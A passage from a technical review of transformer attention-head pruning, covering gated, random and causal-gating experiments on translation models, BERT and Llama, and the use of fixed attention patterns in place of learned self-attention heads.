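| Subtitles | 6 / 9 / 13 | 28 | 19% | 32.27 | 31.84 |

On WMT, the model could lose nearly half of its heads with no loss of BLEU. Removing 60% lowered BLEU by 0.24 points, and removing 82% lowered it by 0.7. Voita writes in a blog post that both models can lose more than half of their heads with a drop of at most 0.25 BLEU, which the table supports. The better-known figure from this work, 38 of 48 heads removed with a drop of 0.15 BLEU, applies only to the encoder's self-attention heads, which proved easiest to prune, so quoting it for the whole translation model overstates the result.

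The subtitle scores hardly depend on the number of heads. They are 32.24 with 104 heads, 32.23 with 61 and 32.27 with 28, all slightly below the full model. If removing heads caused the drop, we'd expect it to grow as more were removed. The drop may instead come from the extra training, or from chance, since the table has only one score per model and doesn't show how much scores vary between runs.

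The models trained from scratch did worse than the pruned ones in every row, by up to half a point. Voita and colleagues suggest that heads are less likely to learn important roles when there are few of them from the start. Behnke and Heafield also report that removing heads before training lowers quality. But the pruned models were trained twice, first normally and then with pruning. The comparison is incomplete because Voita and colleagues don't report whether the new models trained for as long as both rounds together, or how the full model would have scored after the same extra training without a penalty.

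On this task, transformers trained from scratch with only 18% of the usual heads also learned to translate nearly as well as a full model. One with 26 heads, in the places that pruning had picked out, scored 28.41, about 1.2 points below a model with 144. Starting with all the heads and pruning down to 26 recovered about 0.5 of those points. Later experiments with randomly chosen heads tested how much the choice of places matters.

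### Where the surviving heads are

The same $\lambda$ applied to every gate, so keeping a head added the same penalty in the encoder as in the decoder. This makes the counts of surviving heads comparable across the model, unlike the layer-by-layer scores of relevance propagation or the rescaled gradient scores of Michel and colleagues.

Gated pruning removed encoder self-attention heads first. In the mildest subtitle run, it removed 21 of the 48 encoder heads but only 2 of the 48 cross-attention heads. In the most severe WMT run, 10% of encoder heads survived, compared with 19% of decoder self-attention heads and 25% of cross-attention heads.

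Decoder self-attention mattered more on WMT than on subtitles. The mildest WMT run kept 31 decoder self-attention heads and 30 cross-attention heads, so the two kinds were about equally hard to remove. On subtitles, decoder self-attention heads survived at a rate closer to that of encoder heads. Voita and colleagues link this to sentence length. Decoder self-attention keeps the translation consistent with the words already written, and a 24-token sentence has more of those than an 8-token one.

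In the decoder, the lower layers tended to keep their self-attention heads and the higher layers their cross-attention heads. Voita and colleagues conclude that the lower layers mostly do language modelling (working out what could come next in the target language) and the higher layers mostly bring in the source sentence. Michel and colleagues' results support the second conclusion, since only the last cross-attention layer in their model needed several heads. They used a different model and, unlike Voita and colleagues, pruned it without retraining.

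### Which roles survive

Voita and colleagues examined which heads survived in the subtitle model when they pruned only the encoder. They relabelled the heads in each pruned model, using the same tests for positional, syntactic and rare-word heads as before. With 17 of the 48 heads left, every role was still present, and they took this as confirmation that these roles are the most important.

Most of the roles could easily have survived by chance, because several heads often track the same grammatical relation and 17 heads is more than a third of the encoder. If pruning kept 17 heads at random, a role shared by four heads would survive 84% of the time. The rare-word head is a better test because the model has only one that stands out, and it would survive random pruning 35% of the time. Its survival is some evidence that pruning favours it, but a single case is limited evidence.

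Voita and colleagues don't discuss the rare-word head once fewer than 17 heads remain. Their introduction names only positional and syntactic heads as the last to be pruned, and the text doesn't report when training closes the rare-word head's gate. The timing matters because relevance propagation had ranked this head far above every other head in the first layer. If it is pruned well before the positional heads, then a head's relevance within its layer is a poor guide to whether the model can do without it.

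The models with different numbers of heads come from runs with different values of $\lambda$, not from successive snapshots of one model. The "last" heads to be pruned are therefore those whose gates stay open even when the penalty for open gates is high.

### Role drift

As pruning removed more heads, some of the remaining positional heads began to track grammatical relations too, so they passed the tests for more than one role. Voita and colleagues describe the functions as "drifting" to other heads.

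A head can qualify as both positional and syntactic because the positional test allows exceptions for up to one token in ten. For example, if one token in ten is a verb with a subject, a head could attend to the subject at each of those verbs and to the previous token everywhere else.

Heads can change roles during pruning, so the claim that specialised heads survive could mean either that heads with a recognisable role in the original model are less likely to be pruned, or that the heads left at the end have recognisable roles by then. Labels from the pruned model directly support only the second meaning, because a head that tracks subjects in a model with a handful of heads may have had an unrelated role when there were 48. Separating the two would require looking up what each survivor did before pruning and comparing its chances of survival with those of unlabelled heads in the same layer.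 Voita and colleagues describe some of the role changes but don't report such a comparison.

On the other hand, drift is decent evidence that the functions matter. The training objective rewards translating well with few heads, not following grammar, so if subject tracking reappears in another head after the original one closes, it presumably helps the model. The frozen decoder strengthens this argument a little because it still relies on the kind of information that the full encoder supplied. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which functions the encoder needs than of which particular heads it needs.

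### Gates on a frozen language model

Drift can't happen if the model's weights stay fixed while the gates change. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Causal Head Gating*, using four language models from the Llama 3 family with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They froze each model and learned one number per head, a gate that scales the head's output. They wanted to sort heads by their effect on a task, not to shrink the model. Fitting the gates takes minutes because there are so few numbers to learn.

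A single fit would leave an ambiguity. If a gate ends up near 1, the task may need the head, or the head may make no difference and the gate may simply have stayed where it was. Nam and colleagues resolve this by fitting the gates twice, with opposite penalties. They minimise

$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{k} \sigma^{-1}(G_k)$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the correct continuation, $G$ the set of gates, and $\sigma^{-1}$ the inverse of the logistic function, with a limit on its size. When $\lambda$ is positive, the second term nudges every gate towards 1, and the result is $G^+$. When $\lambda$ is negative, it nudges every gate towards 0, and the result is $G^-$. Both fits start from the same gates, which a first fit without any penalty supplies.

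| Kind of head | Gate when nudged open ($G^+$) | Gate when nudged shut ($G^-$) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating: helps with the task | high | high | $G^-$ |
| Interfering: harms performance | low | low | $1 - G^+$ |
| Irrelevant: makes little difference | high | low | $G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$ |

For example, a head with gates of 0.9 and 0.1 gets an irrelevance score of $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. Voita and colleagues pushed gates only towards 0, so their method identifies heads that help enough to outweigh the penalty for keeping them, but it can't distinguish harmful heads from useless ones.

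To check the categories, Nam and colleagues switched heads on and off in order of their scores. Removing facilitating heads lowered the probability of the correct answer, removing irrelevant ones barely changed it, and removing interfering ones raised it.

On tests of syntax and common sense, 63% and 65% of heads, respectively, had irrelevance scores of at least 0.5, and about a quarter had facilitation scores that high. On mathematics, where the models had to write out their reasoning, 53% of heads were facilitating and 39% were irrelevant. The number of heads the same model can spare depends heavily on the task.

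Heads' roles also changed when Nam and colleagues repeated each fit with ten random seeds. On the syntax test, between 68% and 73% of the heads in each model were facilitating in at least one fit, but at most 1.5% were facilitating in all ten. Roles were more stable on mathematics, where 18% to 38% of heads were facilitating in all ten fits. On every task, at most 1.3% of heads were interfering in all ten fits, which suggests that few heads are always harmful regardless of what the other heads do.

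Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several different sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. Duplicate heads would produce this pattern, because the penalty can close the gate on one of the two while the other has to stay open, and chance may decide which. Some of the variation could also be noise in the fitting. Either way, one gated run cannot identify a single definitive set of important heads in a model. Voita and colleagues published one set of survivors for each level of pruning, so it is unclear how many of the same heads a second run would have kept.

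The categories describe how a head affects a task but not what it computes. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) uses the same pair of fits to look for heads responsible for a language model's high-confidence errors. Nam and colleagues also developed a variant that narrows down a head's function by comparing two versions of a task. In one version, the model sees ten worked examples, such as pairs of singular and plural nouns, and has to infer what to do. In the other, it gets a written instruction and a single example. They used five word tasks to fit one set of gates that would preserve performance on one version and destroy it on the other, then tested the gates on a sixth task.

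With gates meant to disable the use of instructions, accuracy on the held-out singular-to-plural task fell from 98% to 0% when the model had an instruction, but only from 98% to 92% when it had ten examples. Gates meant to disable the use of examples reduced accuracy with examples to 0%, but they also reduced accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%. Some of the heads that infer a task from examples may therefore also help to carry it out.

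## Does it matter which heads are kept?

Voita and colleagues found recognisable roles among the heads that survived gated pruning, but they did not test whether the model would have translated just as well with a different set of the same size. If so, the surviving heads' roles can't explain why the pruned model still works. In 2020, Budhraja and colleagues removed random heads from translation models and from BERT, then trained the models further. The same year, Prasanna and colleagues compared the parts of BERT that the gradient score selects with random parts and with the parts it rejects. In both studies, the choice mattered much less than the 2019 papers suggest, if the model could train again after pruning.

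### Random pruning of translation models

Budhraja and colleagues trained transformer-base on 2.5 million sentence pairs for each of two language pairs. They masked a random subset of the 144 heads, trained the model for another 30 epochs (passes through the training data) with those heads off, and averaged the BLEU scores over three random subsets. The table shows the change from the full model's score.

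| Heads removed | English to Russian (full model: 29.09) | English to German (full model: 27.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +0.50 | +0.24 |
| 50% | +0.29 | +0.07 |
| 60% | −0.15 | −0.07 |
| 75% | −0.87 | −0.46 |
| 87% | −1.62 | −1.03 |

Removing 60% of the heads at random lowered BLEU by at most 0.15, and removing 75% lowered it by less than a point. In the last row, only one head is left in each of the 18 attention layers. The gated method lost 0.24 BLEU at 60% on the same language pair with the same amount of data, so choosing heads carefully had no visible benefit up to that point. With about 82% of heads removed, the gated model lost 0.7 BLEU and the randomly pruned models lost about 1.1. The teams' baselines differ, so this comparison is rough.

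Random pruning can succeed even if some functions are essential, as long as several heads share each of them. If four heads share a function, at least one of them would survive 87% of the time when pruning removes 60% of all heads, but only about 41% of the time when it removes 87%. The losses in the table also start to grow somewhere above 60%. The result is therefore evidence that particular heads are replaceable, but it is compatible with their functions being essential.

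### Swapping heads between places

Gated pruning had removed the most heads from the encoder and the fewest from cross-attention. To test whether this distribution matters, Budhraja and colleagues permuted Voita and colleagues' head totals across the three kinds of attention. These are the English-to-Russian scores.

| Heads removed | Fewest left in encoder | Fewest left in cross-attention | Fewest left in decoder self-attention |
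|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 28.96 | 29.00 | 29.13 |
| 60% | 28.48 | 28.78 | 28.48 |
| 75% | 27.95 | 27.96 | 28.04 |
| 82% | 27.24 | 26.95 | 27.83 |

They concluded that there is no consistent preference, and wrote that each arrangement scores highest at least once. Their own numbers don't bear out the second statement. The arrangement with the fewest encoder heads, which resembles the gated one, never comes first, and the one with the fewest decoder self-attention heads comes first three times out of four. (Going by the caption of their table, they also exchanged the decoder and cross-attention totals when copying them, so the first column may not match the gated arrangement exactly.)

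Most of these differences are too small to interpret. The standard deviation between random draws was about 0.67% of the score, or 0.19 BLEU. With three draws per arrangement, an experiment is likely to detect only differences of about 0.45 BLEU or more, and the gaps at the first three levels are all smaller. At 82% they reach 0.9 BLEU, so the distribution of heads may well matter when very few are left, although not in the way that gated pruning would suggest.

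The same table allows another comparison, which Budhraja and colleagues don't make. The models in the first column keep roughly as many heads of each kind as the gated models, but the individual heads were chosen at random. They lost 0.13, 0.61, 1.14 and 1.85 BLEU at successive pruning levels, while the gated models lost 0, 0.24, 0.54 and 0.7. From 60% on, the random choice lost at least twice as much BLEU. The gates may have picked better heads or spread them better across layers, since only the totals of each kind were roughly matched. Closing heads gradually during training may also do less damage than removing them all at once.

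Voita and colleagues had found that the decoder's self-attention heads survive pruning mainly in its lower layers and its cross-attention heads mainly in its higher ones. In a separate test, Budhraja and colleagues examined whether this pattern matters by comparing models that followed it with models that reversed it. Across five levels of pruning, the models that followed the pattern scored higher three times and the reversed models twice, never by more than 0.40 BLEU.

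One of the reversed models had lost 75% of its heads and had a single head in each of the last three cross-attention layers, yet it scored only 0.74 BLEU below the full model. When Michel and colleagues cut only the last cross-attention layer to one head, without retraining, their model lost 13.56 BLEU. The models differ in size and language, but a gap that large suggests that the need for several heads in that layer came mostly from the model's existing weights, and that training could remove it.

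### How much did the extra training help?

The models with a quarter of their heads pruned scored higher than the full models, by 0.50 BLEU on Russian and 0.24 on German. Pruning might have improved them, but they had also trained for 30 more epochs, or 75 million sentence pairs. Budhraja and colleagues don't report whether the unpruned baseline had the same extra training. If it did not, the baseline score is too low and every loss from pruning in the table is an underestimate.

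A rough correction is to use the models with 25% of heads pruned as the baseline, because they also had the extra training. The loss on Russian then rises from 0.15 to 0.65 BLEU with 60% of heads pruned, and from 0.87 to 1.37 with 75% pruned. On German, the corrected losses are 0.31 and 0.70. These losses are still modest, so the main finding holds, but 0.15 BLEU is probably too low an estimate for pruning 60% of heads on Russian.

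### Random pruning of BERT

Budhraja and colleagues masked random heads in BERT and then fine-tuned it for 10 epochs on MNLI, QQP, QNLI and SST-2. Average accuracy fell from 89.9% to 89.0% with half the heads masked, to 87.8% with 60% masked, and to 82.9% with 90% masked. With half masked, accuracy fell by 1.6 points on QNLI but only 0.3 on QQP.

Retraining made a much bigger difference than careful selection. When Li, Cotterell and Sachan reran the gradient method without retraining, BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell to 47.5% with 83% of its heads removed. With 80% of heads removed at random and the model fine-tuned afterwards, accuracy was 78.9%.

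The location of the removed heads mattered in BERT. Budhraja and colleagues removed all the heads from selected layers, leaving the feed-forward networks in place. Choosing top layers rather than bottom ones made little difference. But in 14 of 16 comparisons, removing the heads from middle layers hurt performance more than removing them from the same number of layers split between top and bottom. For example, QNLI accuracy was 86.1% without the heads in four middle layers and 90.5% without those in four outer layers. Removing the heads from the six odd-numbered layers also hurt performance less than removing them from the top six or the bottom six.

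Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2021), in *On the Prunability of Attention Heads in Multilingual BERT*, repeated the experiment on a version of BERT that covers 104 languages. Clearing the middle six layers again hurt performance more than clearing the top or bottom six, on all four tasks. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained many small language models and found that heads within a middle layer resembled each other less than heads within an early or late layer did. If the same is true of BERT, its middle layers have fewer redundant heads, which may explain why clearing them does more harm.

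Retraining helped the multilingual model less in languages other than English. With half its heads removed at random, the model lost about 2% of its accuracy on the four English tasks but about 5% on XNLI, which tests the same task as MNLI in other languages. The team fine-tuned on English examples only, so training could repair what the English task needs directly but had no examples for repairing the link between English and, say, Turkish. On XNLI the bottom layers mattered most, especially for languages unlike English.

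### Selected, random and rejected parts

Prasanna and colleagues compared selected and random components in the same model, which Budhraja and colleagues had not done. They fine-tuned BERT-base on nine GLUE tasks with five random seeds each. To choose what to mask, they used the gradient score of Michel and colleagues, which they extended to feed-forward networks. They masked 10% of the heads and one feed-forward network at a time for as long as the model kept 90% of its original score. They called what remained the "good" subnetwork, which usually held 50% to 70% of the model's weights.

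For each good subnetwork, they built two others of the same size. The "random" one was sampled from all the model's components. The "bad" one contained every component that pruning had removed, plus enough randomly chosen components from the good subnetwork to reach the same size. They tested all three, then reset the remaining weights to their pre-trained values, fine-tuned again, and retested. The table shows average scores before and after this retraining, multiplied by 100. STS-B and CoLA use correlation measures, and the rest use accuracy.

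| Task | Full model | Good | Random | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84 | 76 → 80 | 64 → 79 | 60 → 80 |
| QNLI | 92 | 83 → 89 | 69 → 84 | 63 → 77 |
| SST-2 | 93 | 84 → 87 | 69 → 89 | 62 → 86 |
| MRPC | 84 | 77 → 77 | 48 → 68 | 43 → 68 |
| STS-B | 89 | 80 → 75 | 53 → 79 | 32 → 61 |
| CoLA | 56 | 51 → 50 | 43 → 42 | 34 → 41 |

The choice of components matters a great deal before retraining. After retraining, random subnetworks match the good ones on MNLI, SST-2 and STS-B, and even the bad ones do well on MNLI and SST-2. Prasanna and colleagues describe BERT as a lottery without losing tickets, in reference to the lottery ticket hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that a large network contains small subnetworks, called winning tickets, that can train to full accuracy on their own.

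The pre-trained weights matter. Bad subnetworks averaged 67 over the nine tasks, about the same as an older kind of network with ready-made word vectors. A subnetwork of the same size with random starting weights averaged 52. So the rejected components contain useful information from pre-training, even though the fine-tuned model could do without them.

There are reasons to doubt that all tickets win. On MRPC, the random and bad subnetworks average 68%, exactly the score a model gets by always answering "yes". The scores vary widely between seeds, so some runs probably learned the task and others failed. The good and bad subnetworks also overlap heavily. If each keeps 60% of the components, the good one leaves out only 40%, so a third of the bad one has to come from the good one.

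In an appendix, Prasanna and colleagues reduced this overlap by keeping only the components that had survived pruning with all five seeds. These "super-survivor" subnetworks held 10 to 30% of the model's weights. The researchers compared them with equally small subnetworks made of other components, again after retraining both.

| Task | Super-survivors | Random | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 76 | 75 | 77 |
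| QQP | 87 | 83 | 87 |
| SST-2 | 84 | 85 | 83 |
| QNLI | 83 | 76 | 57 |
| STS-B | 80 | 12 | 13 |
| CoLA | 49 | 15 | 13 |
| MRPC | 71 | 69 | 69 |
| RTE | 50 | 50 | 49 |

They stress that the three kinds did about equally well on six of the nine tasks. But three of those six are uninformative, because none of the small subnetworks did much better than guessing on MRPC, RTE or WNLI (a tiny task that even full BERT fails). Of the remaining six tasks, the choice made little difference on three and mattered on the other three, very much so on two of them. On STS-B, the super-survivors kept most of BERT's score, while the others learned almost nothing.

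This gap may not be due to the heads. The subnetworks also differ in which feed-forward networks they contain, and each feed-forward network has as many weights as 24 heads. The table is good evidence that some small parts of BERT are much more useful than others, but it doesn't show whether the difference comes from attention.

### Survivors change from run to run

If certain heads held knowledge that a task requires, they should survive whenever someone fine-tunes BERT on that task. Prasanna and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for agreement among several judges. Each fine-tuning run counts as a judge that sorts heads into kept and removed. If $P$ is the share of cases on which two runs agree, and $P_e$ the share expected by chance, then

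$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.15 to 0.32 across the tasks. If half the heads survive, two runs would agree on a given head 50% of the time by chance, and with these kappa values they would agree about 58% to 66% of the time. In a plainer account of the work, Prasanna and colleagues wrote that a few heads always survived, a few never did, and survival varied a lot between seeds for about 70%.

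This is striking because all the runs started from the same pre-trained heads and differed only in the random start of the small output layer. Prasanna and colleagues attribute the variation to most heads having almost equally low importance scores, so that small changes decide which are pruned first. They concede that the scores could be close either because most heads are interchangeable or because the score is too insensitive to detect how they differ.

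The results were very different when Prasanna and colleagues removed individual weights, choosing the smallest anywhere in BERT. Nearly the same weights survived with every seed, and the choice of weights mattered even after retraining. BERT scored 54 on CoLA with the selected weights, 16 with randomly chosen ones and 2 with the rejected ones. BERT may tolerate random removal of whole heads better because the remaining heads stay intact, whereas removing single weights at random damages every head.

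*Picking the Underused Heads* (2023) reports that head rankings in BART-large, a model that reads and writes text, shift with the random seed and learning rate, though some heads consistently rank high or low. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) scores BERT's heads by how much their attention contributes to each prediction, and finds that roughly the same heads are most important for similar datasets. The instability seen with the gradient score may therefore come partly from the score itself.

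Bali and colleagues studied a larger source of variation by retraining whole models from random weights. They matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of another copy, comparing attention weights on 100 prompts. In a model with 8 layers, the average similarity was close to 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. The token vectors that the heads add their output to were much more alike across copies. So models can arrive at similar results through different sets of heads, at least in the middle layers.

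### Do the survivors have linguistic patterns?

Whether a head survived pruning in all five runs was almost uncorrelated (0.015) with whether it had a heterogeneous attention pattern, the only kind that Prasanna and colleagues thought could reflect grammar or meaning. Voita and colleagues counted something different, so this result does not directly contradict theirs, although it appears to.

The best-established role that Voita and colleagues found for attention heads was positional: attending to a neighbouring token. In BERT this appears as the diagonal pattern, which Prasanna and colleagues did not count as potentially linguistic. They report that many important heads have this pattern, which they call seemingly redundant. In most tasks, 30 to 40% of the super-survivors' patterns were diagonal. Those heads have a recognisable function by Voita and colleagues' standards.

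The heterogeneous class is also too broad to reveal a few special heads. Suppose half of BERT's 144 heads are heterogeneous, five of those track grammar and always survive, and every other head has a 10% chance of surviving all five runs. The correlation between heterogeneity and survival would be only about 0.09, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 144 heads. So the result is good evidence that irregular attention in general does not protect a head from pruning, but weak evidence about heads that track a particular grammatical relation. Testing those heads would require parser-based labels like those Voita and colleagues used.

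### Changing the heads but not the layers

Random pruning changes both which heads survive and how many each layer keeps. In *Know What You Don't Need*, Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2020) separated the two by removing the same number of heads from each layer whether they chose the heads by a learned score or at random. They trained a small image-recognition network to score heads from pictures of their attention weights, aiming to keep the distances between sentence vectors the same after pruning. They then removed half of BERT's heads, fine-tuned the rest, and averaged the random results over five draws.

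| Task | All heads | Selected half | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.9 | 83.4 | 82.4 |
| QQP | 91.0 | 91.0 | 90.3 |
| SST-2 | 92.4 | 92.3 | 91.8 |
| QNLI | 91.3 | 90.6 | 89.4 |
| MRPC | 85.8 | 85.0 | 80.9 |
| CoLA | 57.8 | 57.3 | 52.4 |

Across Zhang and colleagues' seven main tasks (QNLI was a separate test), the selected half of the heads averaged 81.13, compared with 81.14 for full BERT and 79.26 for the random halves. So which heads are kept does matter, even after fine-tuning and with the number kept in each layer fixed. The advantage is about a point or less on the four tasks that Budhraja and colleagues used, and is largest on MRPC and CoLA, which they had left out as too noisy. Zhang and colleagues also report that some random draws did well and others badly, which the average hides.

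The scoring network had trained on text from the seven main tasks, which could have favoured it, but its advantage was still 1.2 points on QNLI, which it had not seen. Selecting heads does not always help, however. When Zhang and colleagues applied the gates of Voita and colleagues to BERT, the average was only 77.17, below random choice. They attribute this to pruning a model that has already converged, whereas the random halves had all of fine-tuning to adapt.

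A newer experiment on language models suggests the same thing. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, replaced the attention weights of some heads with fixed averages halfway through training. They fixed either the heads whose attention varied least between texts or random heads, with the same number in each layer. With half the heads fixed, final perplexity was 2.5% higher than an ordinary model's for the least variable heads and 3.6% higher for random ones. With a quarter fixed, the increase was nearly twice as large for random heads. The fixed heads still pass on information, so the experiment tests which heads need attention that varies with the text, not which heads can be removed.

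Removing heads at random does more harm when the rest of the model can't adjust. Masking four random heads of XLM-R lowered accuracy by 2.6 points in Held and Yang's experiments, and random masking ruined the frozen GPT-2-XL that Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro tested. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) reports that removing 20% of the heads at random from the smaller GPT-2 raised perplexity on school mathematics problems by 34%. When 12% or fewer of the heads were removed, random choice sometimes did better than the paper's scoring method, a result the paper attributes to chance.

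### Importance with the other heads fixed or free to adapt

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that the early studies disagree because they define importance differently. Under one definition, a head is important if removing it makes the model worse when the other heads stay fixed. Under the other, it is important if the model is still worse after the other heads have adapted to its removal. Wen and colleagues conjecture that importance under the first definition has little to do with interpretability, but that the heads left after joint training under the second tend to be interpretable.

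Each definition has a drawback. Transformers aren't trained to work with one head missing, so a test that keeps the other heads fixed may penalise the model for being in an unfamiliar situation. If the other heads change a lot while adapting, they no longer correspond one to one with the original heads, and they may have roles that the original model didn't use.

| Study | Rest of the model | Did the choice of heads matter? |
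|---|---|---|
| Michel and colleagues | fixed | Yes when removing many, hardly for most single heads |
| Kovaleva and colleagues | fixed | Little, for single heads or layers |
| Prasanna and colleagues, before retraining | fixed | Yes, by 12 points on MNLI |
| Prasanna and colleagues, after retraining | adapts | Little on large tasks, a lot on some others |
| Voita and colleagues | adapts | Not tested against random sets |
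| Budhraja and colleagues | adapts | Location hardly mattered in translation, but did in BERT |
| Zhang and colleagues | adapts | Yes, by about 2 points on average |

The distinction explains much of the disagreement, but Wen and colleagues' conjecture needs amending. Budhraja and colleagues' models could adapt, and they performed nearly as well with random heads as with carefully chosen ones. If pruned models need heads with recognisable roles, then heads that lacked those roles must be able to acquire them. Voita and colleagues saw some evidence of this when grammatical functions moved to positional heads during pruning. Budhraja and colleagues did not label the heads in their retrained models, so it is unclear whether the same happened there. They found that BERT's remaining heads all changed by similar amounts during fine-tuning, with no group accounting for most of the compensation,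 but the size of a change in weights doesn't show whether a head has taken on a new role.

The gated result could therefore mean either that the surviving heads were already special in the full model, or that the model needs certain functions and almost any head can learn them. To separate the two, an experimenter could label the role of every head in one trained translation model, then prune three copies to the same size, one with gates, one at random, and one by keeping only heads with no recognised role. The pruned copies should all have the same number of heads in each layer, and they and an unpruned copy should then train for the same length of time. The experimenter would record BLEU before, during and after this extra training, and label the heads again at the end.

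If the original heads themselves matter, the gated version should stay ahead however long the others train. If only the functions matter, the three versions should converge, and heads that began without a role should end up attending to neighbours, subjects and objects. If the versions converge but those heads don't acquire such roles, the functions were not necessary either. Three random draws would be too few for this test, because with the variation that Budhraja and colleagues reported, detecting a difference of 0.2 BLEU would take about 15 runs of each kind.

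## Can fixed attention patterns replace learned heads?

The positional heads that Voita and colleagues found attend to the previous or next token in nearly every sentence. If that is all these heads do, a fixed rule such as "attend to the previous token" should work as well as learned queries and keys. In 2020, two teams trained translation models in which many or all of the self-attention heads followed such rules. The teams fixed only the attention weights, so each head still learned its value matrix and its block of $W^O$, which determine what information it takes from the tokens it attends to.

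### Seven patterns for the encoder

Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, fixed seven of the eight heads in every encoder layer of transformer-base and left the eighth to learn as usual. That makes 42 fixed heads and 6 learned ones. The decoder kept all its learned attention. The seven patterns were the same in every layer:

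- the current token
- the previous token
- the next token
- the tokens further to the left
- the tokens further to the right
- the whole sentence, with most weight near its end
- the whole sentence, with most weight near its start

The first three patterns each put all their weight on one token, and the others spread it according to a cubic rule. The head that covers tokens further left gives them weights proportional to 1, 8, 27, 64 and so on, counting from the start of the sentence. When it updates the sixth token, it gives the first four tokens weights of 0.01, 0.08, 0.27 and 0.64, so even this wider pattern mostly favours nearby words.

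The table compares BLEU scores for three encoders: one with eight learned heads per layer, one with the fixed patterns, and one with only a single learned head.

| Direction | Training sentences | 8 learned | 7 fixed, 1 learned | 1 learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 11.5 million | 26.75 | 26.52 | 26.26 |
| German to English | 11.5 million | 34.10 | 33.50 | 32.91 |
| English to German | 2.9 million | 25.02 | 24.63 | 23.87 |
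| German to English | 2.9 million | 30.99 | 30.61 | 30.17 |
| German to English | 159,000 | 30.86 | 32.95 | 30.22 |
| English to Vietnamese | 133,000 | 29.85 | 31.05 | 28.67 |
| Vietnamese to English | 133,000 | 26.15 | 29.16 | 25.03 |
| Korean to English | 90,000 | 6.67 | 8.43 | 6.14 |

With little training data, the fixed patterns raised BLEU by 1.2 to 3.0 points. Raganato and colleagues suggest that such patterns are hard to learn from small datasets, so building them in helps. With 2.9 million sentences, the fixed patterns lowered BLEU by about 0.4 points in each translation direction, and neither loss was significant. With 11.5 million sentences, German to English lost 0.6 points, and 0.93 in a variant that treated the pieces of a split word as one token, although Raganato and colleagues write that results do not degrade at this size either.

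To find out which patterns mattered, Raganato and colleagues masked one at a time in all six encoder layers of the trained models. On the 2.9-million-sentence data, masking the previous-token heads lowered BLEU by just over 3 points in both translation directions. Masking the next-token heads or the wider left context lowered it by between 1.4 and 2.9 points. Masking the current-token heads or either of the two whole-sentence patterns made almost no difference.

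Masking the learned encoder heads lowered BLEU by 0.58 and 0.78, so the trained models made some use of them. But new models trained with an eighth fixed pattern (all weight on the last token) in place of the learned head scored 24.64 and 30.56, practically the same as before.

### Gaussian attention in both halves

You, Sun and Iyyer (2020), in *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, went further and fixed every self-attention head in both the encoder and the decoder. Each head's weights follow a bell curve over positions:

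$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{(j-f(i))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $i$ is the position of the token that the head updates, $j$ is the position it attends to, and $\sigma$ is always 1. The centre $f(i)$ is $i-1$, $i$ or $i+1$, depending on the head. For example, when a head centred one token to the left updates "chased" (token 5) in "The old dog quickly chased cats", the curve peaks at "quickly" (token 4).

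| | The | old | dog | quickly | chased | cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from centre | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Weight | 0.004 | 0.054 | 0.242 | 0.399 | 0.242 | 0.054 |

The head gives the subject, "dog", a fair amount of weight only because of its position. Adding "very" before "quickly" lowers the weight on "dog" to 0.054. The weights also may not add up to 1, because You and colleagues cut the curve off at the edges of the sentence without rescaling it. When the same head updates the first word, its weights total only about 0.30.

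They chose the centres on a small English-to-German dataset. The best arrangement had encoder heads attending to the left and right, and decoder heads attending to the left and to the current token. It scored 30.3 BLEU, compared with 27.4 when every self-attention head in the lowest and highest layers attended to the left. They then used this arrangement on the other datasets without further tuning.

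| Direction | Training sentences | All learned | Self-attention fixed | All attention fixed | One learned cross-attention head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 197,000 | 30.0 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 28.2 |
| German to English | 197,000 | 34.4 | 34.8 | 25.7 | 33.3 |
| English to Japanese | 223,000 | 20.9 | 20.7 | 10.6 | 18.5 |
| Japanese to English | 223,000 | 11.6 | 10.9 | 6.1 | 10.1 |
| English to Romanian | 612,000 | 33.0 | 32.9 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
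| Romanian to English | 612,000 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 26.2 | 31.7 |
| English to German | 4.5 million | 26.8 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| English to French | 10.5 million | 40.3 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 37.1 |

Fixing all the self-attention lowered BLEU by at most 0.7 points on seven of the eight tasks and by 1.2 points on the eighth, which had the largest dataset. That larger loss and the German-to-English result of Raganato and colleagues hint that learned self-attention becomes more useful as training data grows, though two cases are weak evidence.

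Translation models still need self-attention. When You and colleagues removed it from both the encoder and decoder of the English-to-Romanian model, BLEU fell from 33.0 to 27.0. Tokens need information from their neighbours, even if the model doesn't need to learn how much weight to give each one. The choice of fixed pattern also matters. In *Synthesizer*, Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020) gave each self-attention head random, frozen attention weights. Their English-to-German model scored 23.89 BLEU, against 27.67 for an ordinary transformer. The score was 27.27 when training could adjust the weights but each head still had to use the same pattern for every sentence.

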